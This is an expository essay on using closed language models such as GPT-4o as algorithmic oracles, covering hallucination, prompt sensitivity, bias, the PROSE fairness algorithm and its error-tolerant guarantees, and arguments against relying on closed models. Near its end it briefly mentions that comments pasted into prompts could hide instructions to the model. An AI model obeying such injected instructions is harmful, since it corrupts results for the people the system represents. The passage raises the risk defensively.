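# Closed language models used as query oracles: hallucination, prompt sensitivity, bias and the lack of guarantees

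## What it means to use a language model as an oracle

A language model is a program that receives text and returns text. Programmers increasingly use one inside a larger procedure to make judgements that ordinary code cannot, such as whether one complaint is more urgent than another or whether a person would agree with a given sentence. The procedure sends the question to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and continues with whatever answer it receives. Computer scientists have long called a component used this way an oracle, and their proofs assume that its answers are correct, or wrong only within stated limits. GPT-4o comes with no such guarantee, and researchers disagree about what should follow from that.

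### Sorting with an oracle

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers any question of one fixed type in a single step. Suppose a program has to sort customer complaints by urgency and can ask an oracle whether any complaint A should come before another complaint B. The program builds a sorted list by inserting each new complaint before the first one that the oracle says it should precede, or at the end if there is none. If the list was in order before an insertion and every reply is right, the list is still in order afterwards. Applying this argument to each insertion shows that the finished list is in order. The same proof works for sorting surnames alphabetically or parcels by weight.

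One wrong reply is enough to break the ordering. If the model wrongly returns "yes" when asked whether a trivial complaint is more urgent than the first one on the list, the trivial complaint goes to the top. A moderately urgent complaint that comes next then gets a correct "yes" against the trivial one and is placed ahead of all the more urgent complaints.

An oracle that is highly accurate on single questions can still be very unlikely to answer a long series without error. Merge sort, a faster method, needs at most 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items. If each reply were right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the chance of 8,977 correct replies in a row would be about 1 in 10^39. The list might still come out nearly in order, but the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes an oracle that makes no mistakes.

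### A language model in the oracle's place

Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Algorithms*, use a language model for the comparison step of a sorting algorithm. Their program pastes two pieces of text into a prompt that asks a yes-or-no question, restricts the model's output to "yes" or "no", and turns the reply into true or false. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. They did this to reduce errors. Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, did badly when asked for the largest of 1,000 random integers, but the same models made almost no errors in a knockout tournament where they compared two numbers at a time. Lall and colleagues claim only that the classical properties still hold if the model's judgements match the truth.

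*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) describes the loop formally. An ordinary machine writes a query *q*, the oracle draws a response from a probability distribution that depends on *q*, and the machine reads the response and continues. Unlike a classical oracle, this one can answer the same query differently each time. The distribution depends on the exact string of characters, so two prompts with the same meaning can have different distributions.

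*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a two-step approach that much later work follows. Researchers first prove that the procedure does what it should, assuming a perfect oracle. They then implement the queries with calls to a language model and measure how close the replies come to the ideal. Fish and colleagues count it as an advantage that the theorems will stay relevant as models improve, since better models will only come closer to the oracle that the theorems assume. This is true, but a theorem that assumes a perfect oracle does not guarantee anything about a procedure whose oracle is only close to perfect.

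### What the user of a closed model can see

GPT-4o is a closed model. OpenAI runs it on its own machines, and a customer's program can reach it only by sending requests. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, a request returns the text of the reply and, if the customer asks, the log probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position. (A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) The customer does not see the training data or the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

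The customer also sees little of what happens on the server. OpenAI used to offer a "seed" setting for requesting repeatable output, and a fingerprint in each reply that customers could use to detect changes to the system behind the service. OpenAI now labels both "deprecated", and it warned that even with a seed, "Determinism is not guaranteed." A customer can request a snapshot, a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but only until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI will withdraw this one in January 2027.

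Some of the variation in replies is deliberate. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how a language model turns a query into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and how the system then selects the next token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1, the system draws with those odds. At temperature 0.5, it squares each number and rescales, so "4" comes up about 78% of the time. At temperature 2, it takes square roots and rescales, and "4" drops to about 47%. As the temperature approaches zero, the system selects the most likely token every time. OpenAI's interface allows values from 0 to 2, with 1 as the default, but many newer models do not let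 users set the temperature. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *openai reasoning*, the company's library deletes the temperature setting from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models (the o1, o3 and o4 series, and GPT-5 onwards) because OpenAI's service rejects it. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists an exception for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

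### Four ways for an answer to go wrong

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents PROSE, a system built on GPT-4o that turns what a group of people have written about a topic into a short list of statements. Each opinion gets space in the list in proportion to the number of people who hold it. PROSE sends GPT-4o two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how far a given person would agree with a given statement, and a generative query asks for a new statement that as many members of a group as possible would support. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia concede that GPT-4o comes "without guarantees on the query answers", and that individual answers can depend heavily on the prompt, contain made-up content and be biased towards some views.

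One example of a discriminative query is how far a reviewer would agree with a given statement, on PROSE's scale from 1 to 6. A 6 means a perfect match, and a 1 means that the statement contradicts the reviewer's opinion or has nothing to do with it. Suppose the reviewer wrote that a contraceptive pill brought clearer skin and two months of nausea, which then passed. The statement is "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down", which comes from one of PROSE's lists. A person might sensibly answer 5.

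A *hallucination* is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. For example, the model might give a review a score of 2 and explain that the reviewer gave up the pill because of weight gain, when the review never mentions weight. PROSE prompts the model for just a number, so the only sign of such an invention would be an odd score. In a generative query, it would appear as a complaint in the group's statement that no member had made. OpenAI also warns on its reference page that when a program lets the model call functions, the model may hallucinate parameters, and that the programmer should check them in code.

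*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in the model's answer when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. For example, a rating might change from 5 to 3 when the prompt lists the scale from 1 up to 6 instead of from 6 down to 1. Wang reports that small wording changes can apparently shift a model's responses a great deal, but leaves a formal demonstration as an open problem.

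Boehmer and colleagues compared two versions of the discriminative query, one for use inside PROSE and a longer one, with step-by-step reasoning, for evaluating the results. They tested both on 51 users of an online deliberation about the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, using five comments that each user had voted up and five that the user had voted down. With either version, the liked comments scored higher on average than the disliked ones for 84% of users. But the size of each user's gap between liked and disliked comments correlated at only 0.13 across the two versions. Boehmer and colleagues welcome the low correlation because they wanted an evaluation independent of the system under test. It is less welcome for anyone who wants an oracle, because both versions are supposed to estimate the same quantity, and their estimates mostly agree in sign but hardly in size. The two prompts are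 not paraphrases of each other, so the low correlation reflects both sensitivity to wording and real differences in what the model is asked to do.

*Run-to-run variation* is a change in the answer when a user submits the same prompt again, such as a score of 5 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. Sampling is one cause. PROSE avoids it by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. With the probabilities in the temperature example, the average is 4.2. This average can still change if something on the server changes the probabilities.

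*Bias* is error that leans in one direction, so averaging over many answers does not remove it. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to favour short, generic statements. Asked a hundred times how far the nausea reviewer agrees with "This pill works", a model might answer 5 every time, and do the same for nearly everyone else who kept taking the pill. To correct for this, they add a second score, also from 1 to 6, for how many of the person's specific points the statement contains. PROSE then subtracts up to one point from the agreement score of a vague statement. Lall and colleagues found two other biases in their comparisons, towards whichever item the prompt lists first and towards the answer "yes". They ask each question in both orders and combine the results, which works because they know which way the error points, so a bias that nobody has noticed can't be corrected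 this way.

### What would count as a guarantee

A *worst-case guarantee* is a proved property that holds for every input. The sorting procedure has one when it sorts numbers and the processor compares them. No one has proved such a property for GPT-4o's replies.

A *statistical guarantee* holds with a stated probability over randomly drawn inputs. Suppose a company draws 500 of a month's queries at random and has people answer them. A standard inequality then gives 95% confidence that the model's error rate over the whole month is within about six percentage points of its error rate on the sample. This guarantee covers the month as a whole and does not identify which answers are wrong.

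A *conditional guarantee* holds only if the oracle's errors stay within assumed limits, and most theorems about imperfect oracles are of this kind. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) assumes that each comparison has a fixed probability below one half of being wrong, independently each time it is made. Under that assumption, a program can ask each question a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, take the majority answer, and sort the list correctly with high probability. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) considers a harder case, in which repeating a question always gives the same answer. Repetition then doesn't reduce errors, so the algorithm has to guard against them in another way.

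Wang defines a "bounded error" oracle as one that answers every query correctly with a probability above one half by some fixed margin, with independent repeats. Some questions put to a language model have a plain right answer, such as "Which of these numbers is larger?", but nobody has shown that the model clears the margin on every one of them. Wang overlooks such questions in concluding that language models fail the test because they are open-ended systems with no fixed criterion of correctness. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that take advice from trained models, makes a more careful claim. A theorem applies if the model's output satisfies its premise, but none of the surveyed work proves unconditionally that a particular language model's output does. Good calibration would not be enough either, because it means only that answers given with 80% confidence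 are right 80% of the time on average, while the definition covers every query.

Benchmark scores also fall short of a proof about every input, because they are averages over a fixed set of test questions. Such an average supports a statistical claim only if the questions are a random sample of the queries that the user will send, which they seldom are. It also does not establish the limit on errors that a conditional theorem needs. PROSE's theorem, for example, requires each score to lie within a fixed distance of the truth, for every person and every statement. The 84% from Bowling Green comes from comparing averages of five scores with averages of five others, which can hide large errors on single statements. It therefore justifies some confidence about the next query, but not a guarantee. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly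 criticize single accuracy scores because they do not measure whether a system behaves the same way twice or how bad its worst failures are. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They studied agents, which carry out whole tasks, so the result applies to single queries only by analogy.

### Four views and what divides them

Boehmer and colleagues hold that designers can accept wrong answers, provided the algorithm's guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. Critics of closed models reply that work that needs guarantees should not depend on a component that outsiders cannot inspect and that its owner can change or withdraw. Others take a more practical approach and would generate many candidate answers to each query, then have a test, a proof checker, a person or another model call choose among them. Still others trust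 only human labels. They would have people answer a sample of the queries, then use those answers to correct the model's answers and calculate how far off the corrected result may be.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If better training can remove most false answers, tolerating the rest takes little extra work. If the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes largely from the way researchers score replies, GPT-4o is more consistent than its reputation suggests. Drawing many answers helps most when the mistakes differ from one answer to the next. If repeated calls or different models make the same mistakes, a hundred draws can agree on a wrong answer. Designers of error-tolerant algorithms need to know how large a closed model's errors are, but it is unclear whether anyone can measure them without asking people, or whether those measurements still apply after the owner changes the model.

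## The view that algorithms can be designed to tolerate wrong answers

Some of GPT-4o's answers will be wrong, and one response is to prove beforehand how much harm errors of a given size can do. The fullest attempt comes from generative social choice, the line of research behind PROSE. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually deals with a short list of options fixed in advance. Voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, could not choose anything between the status quo and a clean break, even if a compromise would have had more support. Fish and colleagues wanted to treat every possible statement as an option. A language model can write new options and predict how people would rate them, but proving anything about one is very hard, so they proved theorems about a perfect oracle and tested the model separately.

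### Proving first and measuring afterwards

Suppose 100 people have described their views on a topic, and the aim is to produce five statements that each represent 20 of them. In each round, the program uses a generative query to request the statement whose 20th-highest rating among unmatched people is as high as possible. It then uses discriminative queries to find the 20 unmatched people who agree most with that statement and matches them to it. After five rounds, everyone has a statement.

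Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. Whenever 20 people would all rate the same statement at 4 or above, at least one of them receives a statement they rate at 4 or above. All 20 are still waiting at the start of the round in which the program sets aside the first of them, so a statement exists that 20 waiting people would rate at 4 or above. A perfect oracle returns one at least as good, and everyone who receives it, including that first person, rates it at 4 or above.

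The generative oracle in this proof is very demanding, partly because its prompt has to contain the views of everyone still waiting. Fish and colleagues also proved that if each generative query can cover only an eighth of the people, some populations force any procedure to send exponentially many queries. Those populations are contrived, since every small set of people must have a separate statement that only its members like. When opinions have more structure, it is enough to query random samples of people, and the samples don't have to grow with the population.

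Fish and colleagues compared 600 ratings predicted by GPT-4 with the ratings that people had given on a five-point scale. The predictions were typically within one point and leaned towards the middle of the scale. Fish and colleagues argue that this lean is harmless because the procedure depends only on the order of the ratings, which is right as long as the lean affects everybody alike. The generative query was harder to check because nobody can find the best of all possible statements to compare GPT-4's statements with.

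In November 2023, the researchers ran the whole procedure on a survey of 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the five resulting statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. In this second sample, 75% said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and 18% said "mostly".

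These ratings are some of the best evidence in this line of work because they come from real people, but the topic was easy. Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data. Without seeing anyone's answers, GPT-4 had written an example statement about letting users opt out, and 49 of the 100 participants in the first survey gave it the top rating. With that much agreement, many sensible lists might have scored well, and the pilot did not test any other list. A later version of the paper reports a pilot on abortion policy, where agreement is harder to reach, and 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented.

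Better models come closer to the perfect oracle that this theorem assumes, but in the worst case even an almost perfect oracle can lead to the lowest possible ratings. Suppose a program looks for statements that people would rate 6, and the discriminative query always returns a score one level too low. The generative query produces a statement that a group would rate exactly 6, but the discriminative query scores it 5, so the program finds no supporters. The program lowers the threshold to 5, receives a different statement that the group would rate exactly 5, and gets scores of 4. This can continue until everybody receives a statement that they rate 1, the bottom of the scale.

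### Putting numbers on the errors

Boehmer and colleagues set out to repair this. They write the discriminative query as DISC(*i*, α), which returns person *i*'s rating of statement α. The generative query is GEN(*S*, ℓ, *x*). For a set *S* of people, it returns the statement of at most *x* words that the largest number of them would rate at level ℓ or higher. Four parameters limit how wrong the answers may be:

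- β is the largest error in a rating. If β is 1, a true 4 may come back as 3, 4 or 5.
- γ allows for missing supporters. If γ is 0.85, GEN's statement needs only 85% as many supporters as the best one.
- δ allows for weaker support. If δ is 1, a request for a statement that people would rate 5 may produce one that they rate 4.
- μ allows for unused words. If μ is 0.85 and the limit is 20 words, GEN's statement has to compete only with statements of up to 17 words. Boehmer and colleagues added this parameter because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

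With all these values, if the best 17-word statement would get a 5 from 20 people, GEN may return any statement of up to 20 words that at least 17 people would rate 4 or higher. A perfect oracle has β and δ equal to 0, and γ and μ equal to 1.

Within these limits the errors can follow any pattern. The theorem on noisy sorting requires independent errors, whereas here a model could mark every conservative one level too low, every time, and still satisfy β = 1. This is an advantage for language models, whose errors often lean in one direction.

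### A fair share of the words

The fairness property, cBJR, adapts balanced justified representation to statements of different lengths. PROSE's tests on drug reviews had 80 people and a limit of 160 words, so each person's share was two words and a 20-word statement needed 10 supporters. Under cBJR, at most nine of the people who would rate a given 20-word statement at 5 or above can end up with a statement they rate below 5, because ten such people would together have enough words for the 20-word statement. A corresponding limit applies for every other rating and length, and for every possible statement, including those nobody has written yet.

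The property also keeps the space each opinion gets in the list proportional to its support. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority's opinion gets nine tenths of the words under cBJR. A list with one equally long statement for each side would mislead its readers.

The algorithm starts with an empty list, everybody waiting, and a required score of 6. It then repeats these steps:

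1. Choose a length, and send GEN a request for a statement of at most that length. Send a separate request for each rating from the currently required score up to 6.
2. Use DISC to score each returned statement for everyone still waiting, and count as supporters those who reach the required score.
3. If the statement with the most supporters has enough of them to pay for its words, add it to the list. Set aside exactly as many supporters as it needs, starting with the highest scores.
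4. Otherwise, move to another length. When no length works any more, lower the required score by one.

Requesting higher ratings than the program requires prevents the slide to the bottom of the scale. When the required score is 5, the program also requests statements that people would rate 6, and those still pass if DISC scores them one level too low.

### The guarantee and why it holds

The main theorem is that the resulting list satisfies (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR. The first number is how many levels a person can lose before the loss counts as a violation. The second is the factor by which a group has to be larger before it has a claim.

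With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, the loss is 3 levels and the factor is about 1.38. A group that wants a 20-word statement needs 14 people instead of 10. Under the theorem, if 14 people would all rate some 20-word statement 6, at least one of them gets a statement that he or she rates 3 or higher. If they would all rate it 5, at least one gets a statement rated 2 or higher. A group whose members would rate it 4 has no protection, because the guaranteed rating would be 1, the lowest on the scale.

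The proof is by contradiction, using the same numbers. Suppose 14 people would give a 20-word statement a 6, yet all of them end up with statements that they rate below 3. If the required score was still 4 or more when the program set aside the first of them, that person's score was at least 4 and the true rating at least 3, which contradicts the assumption. So all 14 were still waiting when the program stopped requiring a score of 4.

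Before giving up, the program requested a statement of at most 23 words that people would rate 6. The 14 people still had 28 words between them, enough for that length. Since 85% of 23 words, rounded up, is 20, GEN's answer had to be measured against the 20-word statement that all 14 would rate 6. At least 85% of the 14 people, or 12, must therefore rate GEN's answer 5 or higher, and DISC must score it 4 or higher for each of them. A 23-word statement needs 12 supporters, so the program would have added this one to the list and can't have given up.

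The error β counts twice because DISC can both undervalue the statement that a group wants and overvalue the one that somebody gets instead.

If β and δ are both 2, the tolerated loss is 6 levels. The scale runs only from 1 to 6, so nobody can lose more than 5, and the guarantee rules nothing out. The same is true even when β = 2 and δ = 1. Boehmer and colleagues describe their guarantee as one that "gracefully degrades", which is mathematically accurate, but on a six-level scale it can weaken very little before it becomes meaningless.

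Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on a loss of 2β + δ. Suppose β and δ are 1 and a small group would rate one statement 4. GEN may return a weaker version that they would rate 3. DISC may then return 2 both for this version and for statements the group would rate 1, since 2 is within one level of each rating. The algorithm cannot distinguish between them, so the group can end up with a statement they rate 1 when a 4 was possible.

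The limit on group size is slightly looser. For a list of 14 statements, with γ and μ at 0.85, no algorithm can guarantee a factor of 1.28, and this algorithm guarantees 1.38. Any large improvement therefore has to come from better answers. The 2025 theorems make precise what Fish and colleagues only expected in 2023, because they give the amount by which fairness improves with each reduction in the errors.

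### What happened in simulations

Worst cases can be rare, so Boehmer and colleagues also simulated populations in which they could compute every correct answer and deliberately add errors. Each of 60 simulated people held one of five positions on each of five issues. A statement took positions on some of the issues, and people rated it higher the closer it was to their own positions.

With perfect answers, the algorithm produced no violations of exact cBJR in 100 simulated populations. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, it produced at least one violation in 45 of them. With β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, it did so in all 100. A reduced version, which tries fewer lengths and requests only the currently required rating, produced violations in 0, 65 and 98 populations under the same three settings. When the researchers chose the errors to be as harmful as possible instead of random, the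 smallest errors produced violations in 68 populations for the full version and 81 for the reduced one.

These counts include small violations that the theorem permits, and the average violation was much smaller than the theorem's limit. People's average rating of their own statement also fell more slowly. For the full version with random errors, it fell from 4.49 to 4.26 at the smallest errors and to 2.95 at the largest, where β and δ were 3.

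Ratings of a full statement in this simulation could run from −7.5 to 12.5, a range of 20 points, while PROSE's scale has a range of five. An error of one level in PROSE therefore corresponds to four points in the simulation, which is more than the largest error that Boehmer and colleagues tried. The encouraging result at β = 1 thus applies to a model much more accurate than one that is sometimes off by a full level in PROSE.

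### PROSE against simpler methods

When Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE, they noticed that GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of like-minded people in a long prompt. PROSE therefore uses ordinary code to find people with similar views by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and GPT-4o only has to write a statement for them within a word limit. For each generative query, PROSE collects several such statements and considers the one with the most supporters, which the theorem allows.

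PROSE departs from the theorem in other ways too. The proof requires the program to try every length from 1 to 160 words. To save money, PROSE tried only 17 lengths for the drug reviews and 12 for Bowling Green, and it rejected very short statements until the required score reached its lowest value. The theorem therefore would not strictly cover the lists PROSE produced, even if all four error parameters were known. This probably matters little in practice, since the cheaper version did nearly as well in the simulations.

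Boehmer and colleagues compared PROSE with four other methods on three sets of drug reviews, each from 80 people, and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green. The "zero-shot" method gives GPT-4o everyone's text and asks for the whole list in one prompt. The "contextless" method gives GPT-4o only the topic. "Clustering" groups people by their embeddings and has GPT-4o write a statement for each group. "Unit cost" is PROSE with five statements of any length, and its lists were two to three times as long as the other methods' length limit. The table shows people's mean score for their own statement, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the share of tested statements that revealed a violation of cBJR.

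| Method | Birth control, balanced | Birth control, imbalanced | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Unit cost | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| Zero-shot | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| Contextless | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

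PROSE had the highest mean score in every column, between 6% and 40% above the other methods, although two of the four differences on the obesity reviews were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison put PROSE at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers used the evaluation scores themselves to match people to statements for the two single-prompt methods but not for PROSE. Doing so would typically have raised PROSE's mean by about 15%.

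The lists are less impressive to read. The one for the balanced birth control reviews contains both "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and "This pill works well after initial side effects subside", and it ends with the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues attribute the repetition to the algorithm. A long statement that suits a large group often just misses the required score. A shorter one then reaches that score with a few members of the group, and the program sets them aside. By the time the required score has dropped far enough for the long statement, too few of its supporters remain. The group's members still get statements that match their views, so cBJR does not penalise the repetition.

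These methods take a lot of computation. PROSE used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens per dataset and ran for 31 to 65 minutes. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also mentions that generative queries require many model calls.

A more serious problem is that the scores in the table came from GPT-4o. The people who had posted the drug reviews online were not available to rate anything, so Boehmer and colleagues treated GPT-4o's scores under their longer evaluation prompt as the truth. If GPT-4o misreads a certain kind of reviewer under both prompts, PROSE will serve those reviewers badly and the evaluation will not reveal it. This makes the contextless method's score of 3.15 on the obesity reviews a little worrying. GPT-4o was given none of the reviews when it wrote that list, so either the reviews are very predictable or the evaluation is easy to score well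 on.

The violation rates have a similar weakness. The researchers tested 100 statements per dataset, all drawn from those PROSE had generated. But the theorem covers every possible statement, and a good one that GPT-4o never generated could not show up as a violation.

One independent signal supports PROSE. Each drug review came with a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers withheld from the system. People whom PROSE matched to the same statement had usually given similar ratings, although some who gave middling ratings were grouped with people who gave extreme ones.

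### The check against real votes

The only direct comparison of PROSE's discriminative query with human judgements is the Bowling Green test, in which each of the two prompts gave the right answer for 84% of users. The test covered only 51 of the dataset's 2,031 users, those who had cast at least five votes each way on other people's comments. With so few users, the 95% confidence interval runs from 72.5% to 92.1%. These users are also unusually active voters, and may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

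The two prompts were both right about 39 users and both wrong about four. For the other eight, only one prompt was right, four times each. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.41. Boehmer and colleagues call this "fair to moderate agreement".

Both prompts were wrong about the same four users, which casts some doubt on the independence that Boehmer and colleagues infer from the correlation of 0.13. If each prompt erred independently on eight of the 51 users, they would both be wrong about only one user on average. Four cases are too few to prove much, but we would expect this overlap if two prompts to the same model tended to make some of the same mistakes.

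### What the theorem needs and nobody has measured

None of these tests gives a value for β. An up or down vote does not reveal whether the voter would have rated the comment 4 or 6, so the Bowling Green data could not show how far off a score was, even with thousands of users.

Better data would help only up to a point, because β is a maximum. Suppose researchers asked people for their true ratings of 500 randomly chosen statements and found no error larger than one level. They could then be 95% confident that larger errors occur in fewer than about 0.6% of cases. In a run of PROSE that scores 20,000 pairs of people and statements, up to about 120 scores could still have larger errors.

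In the example with 14 people, a single wrong answer can leave all of them with statements they dislike. Suppose GPT-4o returns a 5 for a statement that one member would rate 1. The program may then set her aside with that statement, and the 13 who remain are too few to have a claim.

By definition, β has to hold for every person and every possible statement, but the proof uses it only for the queries that the program sends. If every answer in a run were accurate enough, the list would be fair, whatever GPT-4o might have returned for other questions. But nobody can know that a particular run met this condition without asking people about every pair of person and statement.

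The limits on generative queries are even harder to establish. Measuring γ requires knowing how many supporters the best possible statement has. Finding a better statement than GPT-4o's would prove that γ is lower than hoped, but a better statement may exist even if a search fails to find it.

Boehmer and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that the algorithm does not need to know how large its errors are. The same program earns whatever guarantee the errors happen to allow. If a better model replaces GPT-4o, the guarantee improves without any retuning, and nobody can spoil it by guessing β wrongly in advance. (They do have a variant that closes the remaining gap in group size when all statements cost the same, and that one needs to know γ and μ.)

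The reply addresses a worry about running the algorithm, but a reader of the finished list who does not know β still cannot tell whether its guarantee is strong or empty. The program works the same way in both cases. The little evidence on the size of errors is not reassuring. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions were "typically" within one point on a five-point scale, which implies that some were further off, and their study used much richer information about each person than a drug review provides.

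In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Boehmer and colleagues argue that "establishing trust in the queries is sufficient for trust in the whole process". The argument has some merit. It is hard to check whether a list of statements is fair to 80 people, but the theorem reduces most of that question to many easy ones about whether a person would agree with a sentence, which one can check by asking the person. However, the theorem requires trust in the worst answer, which an average score cannot provide.

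Some errors may also be deliberate. PROSE pastes people's comments into its prompts, and Boehmer and colleagues warn that someone could hide instructions to the model in one. An attacker who succeeds has no reason to keep the errors below β. Boehmer and colleagues recommend using such systems at most to inform political decisions.

### Asking the model for samples

A newer approach avoids some of these difficulties by requiring less of the model. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, look for a single statement that a divided group can accept. They have in mind systems like the Habermas machine, which uses a language model to draft group statements and selects one by a voting rule that favours majorities. They base their guarantee for minorities on the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin.

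The proportional veto core is based on the idea that a group's power to block a statement should match its size. It consists of the statements that no group can block. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than 70% of all statements. Since the number of possible statements is unlimited, Chooi and colleagues measure a set's share by how often a random source, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, produces statements in that set. They also add a margin ε, so the 30% group needs a set with a share of more than 70% plus ε.

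Their generative query is one random draw from that source. Because the draw does not have to be the best statement for anyone, it can't fall short of that standard, and the parameters γ, δ and μ are no longer necessary. The algorithm draws a large number of statements and then picks voters at random, one at a time. Each voter removes the remaining statement they like least, until only one is left. With high probability, that statement is in the core up to the margin ε.

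The number of draws does not depend on the number of voters, but it is large. For a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many voters. The first voter would have to find their least favourite among thousands of statements. Chooi and colleagues show that voters can compare two statements at a time instead, but the simple method they describe would take about 58 million comparisons. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can use fewer draws or strikes in the worst case.

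The statistical guarantee depends on Chooi and colleagues' assumption that every answer about a voter's preferences is correct. They have no counterpart to β. People could answer for themselves if the numbers were smaller, but when a language model answers for them, the answers may again be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the source of the statements. If the model rarely writes anything that a minority likes, the minority will struggle to find enough alternatives to block what it dislikes. Chooi and colleagues accept this and advise choosing a source that voters on all sides find acceptable.

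Much smaller samples were enough in the experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to play 100 different characters as voters and to write 100 statements on each of six political topics. A voting rule that always picks from the core was given only 20 voters and 20 statements, yet its choices needed an average margin of at most 0.0014 to count as common ground for all 100 voters.

Statements that a GPT model wrote directly as common ground did nearly as well when the voters were a cross-section of the population, but much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, a statement that the model wrote from the topic alone needed an average margin of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a statement picked at random and 0.001 for the voting rule. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced its margin to 0.11. A procedure that lets voters reject the model's statements was therefore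 far less sensitive to how the model judges common ground than one that relies on the model to find it. However, gpt-5-mini simulated the voters, so its rankings were correct by definition, and the experiments cannot show what happens when a model misjudges a real person.

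## The view that closed models are unfit for work that needs guarantees

A measurement of GPT-4o's errors describes the system OpenAI was running on the day of the test. Outsiders cannot inspect that system, and OpenAI can change it or shut it down. Critics of closed models therefore argue that nobody should use one as a tool for research or decision-making without explaining why an open model would not be adequate.

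Suppose a city council uses PROSE to summarise residents' comments, and a year later one resident complains that the list misrepresents her. To find out what went wrong, the council would want to run her comment through the system again. It might get a different score for no visible reason, or discover that OpenAI had replaced or withdrawn the model. Either way, it could not establish how the system produced the original score.

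### The case for requiring a justification

Researchers began to make this argument soon after ChatGPT appeared. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarises the political scientist Arthur Spirling's warning that companies might change their training data and business models at any time, and his call for researchers to build open models together. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes a rule from the language researcher Anna Rogers that nobody can require a comparison with a model unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. The title of Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) states their demand: *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*, discuss the merits and limits of such models for social science.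 In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use of any model.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this view in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They point out that a finding about a model is useful only if it applies to the model's future behaviour, so the model's name has to keep referring to the same system. Researchers also need to know what the system consists of, but a commercial product may surround its language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and a customer can't tell which part produced an answer. Many studies also need more than the text of a reply, such as the probability of an answer that the model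 did not give. Michaelov and colleagues think a reviewer may reject a paper that uses a closed model without addressing these problems.

Some of these objections matter less for an oracle than for a study of language models. PROSE's users want to learn about people, so it doesn't matter to them whether the network or a filter produced a score of 4, as long as they know how far off the whole system's scores can be. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate a closed product as a whole if its version were fixed. Beyond the text, PROSE's scoring needs only the probabilities of six digits, which OpenAI can return. The objection about stability still applies, because an error rate measured this month is of little use next month if the system has changed.

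### Why an identical prompt gets different answers

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always selects the most likely token and so should give the same reply every time. These differences start with rounding in the model's calculations.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

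A language model calculates the score of each possible next token from long sums of this kind. Horace He showed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the unpredictable finishing times of a graphics processor's parallel cores are mostly not why the order of addition varies, although many people assume they are. When he repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit, and the usual calculations for producing a reply contain no step in which the finishing order matters.

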